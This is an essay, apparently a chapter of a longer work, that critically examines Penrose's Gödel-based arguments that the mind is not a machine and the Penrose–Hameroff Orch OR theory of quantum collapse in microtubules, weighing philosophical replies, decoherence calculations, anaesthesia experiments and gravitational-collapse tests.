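In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose addressed the possibility that a mathematician is a machine too complicated for anyone to check. He argued that mathematicians don't accept results on the authority of obscure rules, but break a proof into steps that anyone can see are right. That is true of proofs, but it doesn't tell us much about the brain that finds and judges them. English speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to write down the rules their brains use. His later version of the conclusion is that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Many of his critics accept this, since mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that nobody can prove to be sound.

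*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a cleverer argument, which most reviewers missed. Penrose's 1996 version runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematical reasoning that is open to me in principle. For short, "I am F".
2. My reasoning is sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On our supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
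3. A sound system is consistent, so its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
5. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. F captures all my reasoning, so F proves this conditional. F′ also has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F. Nothing depended on the choice of F, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

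Penrose infers that F is sound from the supposition that he is F and the soundness of his own reasoning. So, unlike Lucas, he doesn't need to inspect F and verify that it is consistent.

### Can we know that our own reasoning is sound?

Mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the gap, and Gottlob Frege's foundations for arithmetic were inconsistent. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that he is describing the ideal that mathematicians aim at. He adds that if human reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse. This seems too strong. Feferman points out that all the mathematics science uses can apparently be carried out in a system as safe as Peano arithmetic. We can trust that system without trusting everything an ideal mathematician might come to believe.

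Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, grants that our reasoning is sound but denies that we can know this with mathematical certainty. Suppose I knew that my beliefs are consistent, where "belief" means unshakeable mathematical conviction. Using Gödel's method, I can construct a sentence H equivalent to "I do not believe H". If I believed H, I would believe that I believed it, and I would also believe that I didn't, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. I know that they are consistent, so I can conclude that I don't believe H, which means that H is true. But I have now proved H, so I believe it, and my beliefs are therefore inconsistent.

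This argument does not assume that I am a computer. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong premise for his contradiction, because claiming to know that one is sound leads to a contradiction even without F.

Penrose answers by limiting the claim. He imagines a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. It can privately be certain, without contradiction, that all its assertions are true, because Chalmers's sentence H is not a P-sentence and the reasoner never has to assert it. Penrose is right about this, and he says that his own argument needs soundness only for P-sentences.

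However, step 2 then fails. If F′ proves some P-sentence S, that means only that F proves "if I am F, then S". To conclude that S is true, we have to trust F about that conditional, which is about me and is not a P-sentence. Step 5 has the same problem. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs the argument and finds that restricting its principles to arithmetic makes it fail at these steps, while leaving them unrestricted makes them inconsistent. Penrose therefore needs an intermediate restriction, and nobody has found one that works.

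### A machine that doesn't know which machine it is

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. This is because if some sound system F proved exactly what the ideal human mind can prove, then G(F) would be a truth that no human could prove. Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine, but he thought he had proved only the either-or statement. His theorem leaves open the possibility that the mind is a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

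*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends the disjunction to human minds that make mistakes but correct them, so that their knowledge converges on the truth over time. It concludes that if such a mind is computable, human reason has an absolute limit.

Penrose finds it far-fetched that we could be running an algorithm we are unable to recognise as sound. His doubt would be reasonable if F were a short list of axioms and rules, because we could check them one by one. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, considers a program that simulates Penrose's brain. It would describe every particle in the brain and include rules for how the particles' states change, but it would contain no mathematical axioms. Penrose couldn't read it in a lifetime, let alone prove that every mathematical claim it produces is true. A bigger brain wouldn't help him, because simulating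 it would take a new and longer program. Scientists might one day tell him that the program matches his brain, and Gödel's theorem wouldn't prevent this, because their evidence would come from scanners and the theorem rules out only a purely mathematical proof.

Penrose also asks where such an algorithm could have come from. Our ancestors were not selected for understanding set theory, and engineers who built a mathematical robot would know the procedure they used. He thinks this knowledge would be enough to construct the robot's formal system and apply the Gödel argument again. But natural selection could have favoured general abilities that later turned out to be useful in set theory. And engineers who train a neural network know the training procedure completely, yet they can't prove that the network will assert only truths.

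### What Koellner's analysis leaves standing

Arguments like these are hard to assess because "everything the ideal mind can prove" has no agreed definition. Koellner deals with this by granting Penrose generous assumptions: the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. Gödel's disjunction follows from these assumptions, as Gödel thought. But William Reinhardt proved that they are consistent with the mind being a Turing machine, so no argument from them alone can show that it isn't one. Timothy Carlson proved that the mind could even know that it is a Turing machine, though not which one.

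Penrose's later argument needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth. Such a notion can lead to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false." In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner builds a system called DTK that can handle this notion of truth. In DTK, the argument is invalid, and neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted.

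Corradini and Galvan (2022) defend a weaker version of the argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They argue that the steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if reinterpreted in terms of arithmetic. They conclude that if a formal system matches the ideal mind on arithmetic, the mind knows at least one non-arithmetical truth that the system cannot derive. But this doesn't give Penrose a theorem of arithmetic that people can prove and machines can't. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2024) add that a machine might surpass the mind in mathematics, in which case no human could know that the machine was consistent.

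### From an ideal mathematician to an emulated brain

Even if some version of the argument worked, it would show only that no sound formal system captures what an ideal mathematician could prove. An emulated brain would get tired, misremember and sometimes accept a bad proof, as a real one does. Its mathematical opinions don't have to be sound, or even consistent, so a theorem about the limits of sound systems doesn't rule it out.

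The ideal mathematician also has unlimited time, whereas a real person leaves only a finite record of behaviour, and any finite record is computable because a program can simply contain it. Someone who produced one mathematical statement every second for a hundred years would produce about 3 billion, which a program could store as a list. Maudlin extends this to conversation, arguing that a person can understand only finitely many questions in a lifetime, so in principle a program could store that person's reply to every possible sequence of them.

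Penrose's response was "be reasonable!" The number of stored replies would multiply with every question (if each question had just two possible forms, a hundred questions would need about 10³⁰ entries), and whoever wrote the correct answers would need to understand the mathematics. He also points out that astronomers infer laws of motion from their observations of the planets, even though those observations are finite and a computer could store them too. These are fair points against treating a giant table as an explanation of thought, but they turn his argument from a proof into an inference to the best explanation. That inference would need evidence that human mathematicians do things best explained by an uncomputable ability.

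Maudlin also objects to the step from mathematics to physics. A computer can calculate the planets' orbits even though the planets don't do calculations. Likewise, mathematicians might understand mathematics without following an algorithm while every particle in their brains obeys computable laws. Penrose would have to show that understanding changes what the particles do in a way that no computer could reproduce.

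### The AI proofs of 2026

Much of the appeal of Penrose's argument comes from the looser idea that mathematics requires insight and machines have none. Penrose wrote that sensitive enough questions would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. Even Feferman, who thought the Gödel argument added nothing, agreed that machines can't share the understanding that mathematicians rely on. He observed that mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, not by listing every possible proof.

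In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A later version has 76,000 lines. Even with only two options for each line, the number of candidate proofs of that length has nearly 23,000 digits, too many for a blind search. Claude must have been choosing promising ideas over unpromising ones, which is what insight was supposed to do.

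This is strong evidence against the loose claim, but it doesn't bear on the strict one. The strict claim is that no single formal system could prove everything that an ideal mathematician could, and Penrose never denied that a machine could print any particular theorem. Lean is itself a formal system, and a program that listed every valid Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach this one, though not in the lifetime of the universe. Human achievements can't establish Penrose's claim either, because any theorem that a person proves is also provable in some formal system.

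The proof settled Koellner's example. Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added is consistent, and people know this from a proof that a machine largely found. Anyone who accepts the proof also trusts Lean's axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean cannot prove that these axioms are consistent from those axioms alone. Mathematicians trust them because they have studied what the axioms mean and have never run into a contradiction. Penrose would call this understanding, but his argument gives no reason why a computer couldn't weigh the same evidence.

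## Penrose and Hameroff: quantum collapse in microtubules

If Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem were right, something in the brain would have to do what no computer can simulate. He looked for it in quantum mechanics. But standard quantum mechanics is computable, so he had to propose new physics.

### Why ordinary quantum effects are not enough

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a state that combines several alternatives, such as different positions. Each alternative has a number called an amplitude, and the Schrödinger equation determines how the amplitudes change over time. Anyone who measures the particle finds only one alternative. In the textbook account, the superposition collapses at that moment, and the amplitudes determine the probability of each outcome.

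A computer can handle both parts. It can step the amplitudes forward much as it steps a neuron's voltage forward, and it can choose the outcome of a collapse with a random number, as it does for an unreliable synapse. The difficulty is that a system of n two-state particles has 2ⁿ amplitudes, so 300 particles have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program can avoid storing them all by adding up their contributions one at a time, but this takes far too long to be practical. A Turing machine has unlimited time, so if the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, emulating it would be possible in principle, though in practice it might take another quantum computer.

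Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, accept this. They describe a superposition as evolving "deterministically and algorithmically" until it collapses, and they place the non-computable step in the collapse. Under Penrose's proposal, called objective reduction, a large enough superposition collapses without anyone measuring it, and neither chance nor an algorithm selects the outcome.

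### The collapse time and the number of proteins

Penrose's reason for expecting such a collapse comes from gravity. Mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once would put space-time into a superposition of two shapes. He argues that this is unstable and estimates how long it lasts on average:

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object, E_G is the energy needed to pull one copy of the object away from the other against their mutual gravity. A superposition collapses sooner when more mass is displaced, so a lone electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years.

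Hameroff suggested that this happens in the brain's microtubules, which are hollow tubes 25 nanometres across, built from a protein called tubulin. Cells use them as scaffolding and as tracks for transporting cargo. In the theory that he and Penrose developed, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), each moment of consciousness is a collapse that involves a great many tubulins at once.

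In the original version, the collapses are synchronized with brain rhythms. One cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, so E_G has to be 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ / 0.025, or about 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules. (Hameroff and Penrose's paper gives 10⁻²⁹ joules at one point, which doesn't fit their formula.) The calculated energy is about a trillionth of the thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G is an uncertainty in energy that sets the timing, and doesn't have to move anything.

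To find how many tubulins this takes, they assume that a tubulin's atomic nuclei shift by about 2.5 femtometres between its two states, roughly the radius of a carbon nucleus. Each carbon nucleus then contributes about Gm²/a, or 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of the nucleus and a its radius. The collapse therefore needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin weighs as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, which gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's figure is 2 × 10¹⁰. If each neuron has about a billion tubulins and one in a thousand takes part, their figure corresponds to 20,000 neurons.

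In Hameroff and Penrose's theory, a neuron's tubulins carry out a quantum computation while the neuron adds up its inputs, and this computation can spread to neighbouring neurons through direct electrical junctions. The collapse selects one pattern of tubulin states, which influences whether the neuron fires and so affects behaviour. As a sign of this influence, Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings in which the voltage at which cortical neurons fired varied from spike to spike. But David McCormick and colleagues showed in 2007 that ordinary Hodgkin–Huxley models also produce this variation if the spike starts in the nerve fibre and spreads back to the cell body, where the electrode is.

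### Whether the quantum states could last

Superpositions are fragile because anything that collides with an object in two places carries away information about where it is. This is called decoherence, and warm, salty water is full of particles that cause it. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how fast it would act. He considered an electrical disturbance of about a thousand elementary charges travelling along a microtubule, in a superposition of two positions at least 24 nanometres apart. The nearest ion alone would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A 25-millisecond cycle is 250 billion times longer. For a neuron that is both firing and not firing, which puts a million sodium ions in two places, he calculated a decoherence time of about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

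Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002 in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* They agreed with Tegmark about neurons but objected that his travelling disturbance is not part of Orch OR. They replaced his 24 nanometres with the femtometre shift of the nuclei, treated tubulin as a dipole (with positive and negative ends) and accounted for water weakening electric forces. They calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that a gel of the protein actin around the microtubules, with ordered layers of water, could extend this to between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

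They were right that Tegmark had modelled something else, but most of the increase in their decoherence time comes from using a smaller separation. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) uses a similar dipole with separations like Tegmark's and gets about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. The small separation is also hard to defend. In Hameroff and Penrose's account, the nuclei shift by femtometres because electrons shift by about a nanometre, and nearby ions respond to the electrons as well. Using a nanometre instead of a few femtometres brings the time back down to around a nanosecond or less.

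Hagan and colleagues also used the dipole of a single tubulin, but the theory requires 20 billion tubulins in one superposition, and an ion near any of them could destroy it. Tegmark divides by the number of particles for this reason. Dividing even a coherence time of 10⁻⁴ seconds by 2 × 10¹⁰ gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, which is shorter than his original figure. The shielding would have to be almost perfect, and nobody has observed such shielding in a living neuron.

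In a 2014 paper, Hameroff and Penrose proposed a way to shorten the time that the superposition must survive. Two vibrations near 10 megahertz that differ by 40 Hz produce a 40 Hz beat, just as two slightly mistuned violins produce a beat when played together. The superposition then needs to survive for only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. But a faster collapse requires more mass, and they estimate that it would involve a billion neurons.

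Chemists have also argued that tubulin can't switch states as the theory requires. Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues made this case in 2009 in *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*. In the early theory, tubulins changed shape in step. The only known way to drive this is to break down GTP, a fuel molecule, which would use too much energy and release too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose conceded the point and now rely on shifting electron clouds or electron spin. In 2014 Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues called the new version "not scientifically justified" in *The revised Penrose-Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*.

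Microtubules show some quantum effects at room temperature. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues studied tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits it. Their calculations predicted superradiance, in which many molecules share one packet of energy and emit it faster than they would separately. In solution, tubulins re-emitted about 11% of the light they absorbed when separate and about 18% when assembled into microtubules, which fits the prediction.

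This result counts against the idea that warm protein destroys every collective quantum effect, but the effect is very different from the one Orch OR proposes. The energy is gone within nanoseconds and hardly moves any mass. An ultraviolet photon also carries over 150 times the typical thermal energy in the brain, where such light is extremely scarce. In a related experiment, described in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), energy from absorbed light travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, less than the 8-nanometre length of a single tubulin. With an anaesthetic present, it travelled 5.6 to 5.8 nanometres. The experimenters attributed the reduction to a change in how the surroundings screen electric forces.

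### Whether microtubules matter for consciousness

Anaesthetics cause a reversible loss of consciousness, so it makes sense to study their effect on microtubules. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight male rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules and makes them more stable. They timed how long each rat breathed isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, before it could no longer right itself when turned on its back. After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, and seven of the eight took longer than before. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

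However, every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have been becoming tolerant to the gas. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer after about ten weeks of sessions. The researchers' most cautious estimate was that tolerance could explain 40 of the 69 seconds in the main experiment, which they thought was too little to account for the result. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the whole effect ran from 13 to 43 seconds, and a 40-second tolerance effect could account for almost any value in that range. The experiment didn't include a group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule, which would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

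Michael Wiest, who led the work, cites more evidence in *Conscious active inference II* (2025). He says a study in mice "dramatically confirmed" the interaction. He also cites an experiment in which an anaesthetic immobilised tadpoles by acting on their microtubules, and surgical patients who were slightly resistant to anaesthesia after chemotherapy with microtubule drugs. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical 2026 review, mentions a study that broadly replicated the rat result with other microtubule drugs. So the effect may well be real, even though the rat experiment alone is weak evidence for it.

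Even if the effect is real, it could have an ordinary explanation. Neurons use microtubules to carry supplies to their synapses, and a drug that interferes with this could change how a brain responds to anaesthetics. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "potentially consistent with classical models of consciousness". They argue that Orch OR deserves more credit because it predicted that microtubules would matter, while rival theories made no prediction. That is fair, but the support is modest because a prediction that specifies only the direction of a drug's effect is fairly easy to satisfy.

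Supporters also point out that no one has found a single receptor that explains all anaesthesia. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) takes this to leave room for an explanation based on quantum states in tubulin. But the reason may be that anaesthetics act on several targets. Experiments with mutant mice indicate that receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, contribute to the effect of the anaesthetic isoflurane.

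The 2026 review proposes a more demanding test. An anaesthetic's strength correlates closely with how well it dissolves in oil. If anaesthetics work by damping quantum vibrations in microtubules, the damping should increase with the dose and be greater for stronger anaesthetics. So far only computer models have shown this pattern.

Perhaps the most suggestive result comes from experiments on mice with xenon, an anaesthetic. Xenon isotopes whose nuclei have spin worked less well than those without it, though their chemistry is nearly identical. The result doesn't involve microtubules directly, but if it holds up, a quantum property affects anaesthesia. However, spin obeys standard quantum mechanics, so a computer can simulate it.

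### Whether gravity causes collapse

The physicist Lajos Diósi independently arrived at nearly the same collapse formula earlier than Penrose, and he added an equation for how the collapse unfolds. In this equation, collapse gives every particle small random kicks, which make charged particles emit radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation with a germanium detector shielded by copper and lead, deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy.

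The expected radiation depends on R₀, the length over which the mass of each nucleus is spread. If nuclei were points, E_G would be infinite and superpositions would collapse instantly. Penrose sets R₀ to the quantum spread of a nucleus's position, which is about 0.05 ångströms in the cold germanium crystal (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The predicted number of extra detections for this apparatus was 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³, with R₀ in metres, which gives about 140,000 for Penrose's value. In 62 days the detector recorded 576 events, of which known sources of radiation accounted for about 506. The team concluded that R₀ must be greater than 0.54 ångströms, about eleven times Penrose's value.

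In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), including Diósi and others from the original team, explain that the experiment excluded Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's value for R₀. It did not refute gravitational collapse in general, as people often think it did. Since then XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, has raised the minimum value of R₀ to 4.5 ångströms. But Penrose has never supplied an equation for the collapse, so his formula for its timing predicts no radiation and remains untested.

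R₀ also matters for Orch OR, because the count of 20 billion tubulins treats each nucleus as a sharply located ball a few femtometres wide. If its mass is spread over a much larger distance, shifting it by 2.5 femtometres leaves the two mass distributions almost completely overlapping. The energy for each nucleus then falls to roughly

$$E \approx \frac{G m^2 s^2}{2R_0^3}$$

where s is the shift. Hagan and colleagues use the same approximation for partly overlapping spheres. With Penrose's own 0.05 ångströms, a 25-millisecond collapse would take about 7 × 10²⁰ tubulins. At a billion per neuron, a whole human brain has only about 10²⁰. With the Gran Sasso minimum, the number rises to about 10²⁴. Hameroff and Penrose do acknowledge a "large uncertainty" about how smeared out the nuclei are, but here it makes the difference between a small patch of brain and more tubulin than the brain contains.

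Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues examined this problem in *At the Crossroad of the Search for Spontaneous Radiation and the Orch OR Consciousness Theory* (2022). They concluded that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest version of gravitational collapse. Hameroff and Penrose could still use a different version, but they would have to specify it and redo the count.

A direct test would put a fairly heavy object in two places at once and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and colleagues proposed using a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds. The molecules that physicists have put into superposition are billions of times lighter. Existing quantum computers can't provide this test because so little mass moves in them. *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?* (2021)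 puts the gravitational collapse time of one superconducting qubit, the basic unit of such a computer, at 2.5 × 10²⁹ seconds, whereas the qubit's superpositions lasted 25 microseconds.

### What would show that the collapse is non-computable

None of these experiments tests whether a computer could simulate the collapse. Suppose they had all supported Orch OR, showing that superpositions of tubulin last 25 milliseconds, that anaesthetics work by disrupting them, and that gravity ends them. An emulation could still include the microtubules, calculate E_G, and pick each outcome with a random number. Diósi's equation already describes how to do this. The emulation would fail only if the real outcomes followed a pattern that no program could generate, and if that pattern affected which neurons fire.

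Physicists could look for a pattern by preparing the same superposition many times and recording how it collapses. Standard quantum mechanics predicts independent random outcomes with fixed probabilities, so a reliable departure from them would be a major discovery. Hameroff and Penrose warn that random disturbance from the surroundings would completely mask any non-computable influence. The object would therefore have to stay isolated until gravity caused the collapse, and nobody can yet do that experiment. Ordinary measurements involve such disturbance, so their random-looking outcomes don't count against the theory.

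Even a clear pattern might follow a computable rule, and data alone could never exclude this, because any finite list of outcomes is computable. Evidence of non-computability would have to come from a precise new law that implied something uncomputable and kept passing tests. For example, a law might imply that the nth collapse in some device shows whether the nth computer program eventually halts. Researchers could check many of the "halts" answers by running the programs, and some of the "runs forever" answers by proof. A long run of correct answers on hard cases would be impressive evidence. Penrose hasn't proposed a law of this kind, so researchers have no specific non-computable effect to look for in a neuron.
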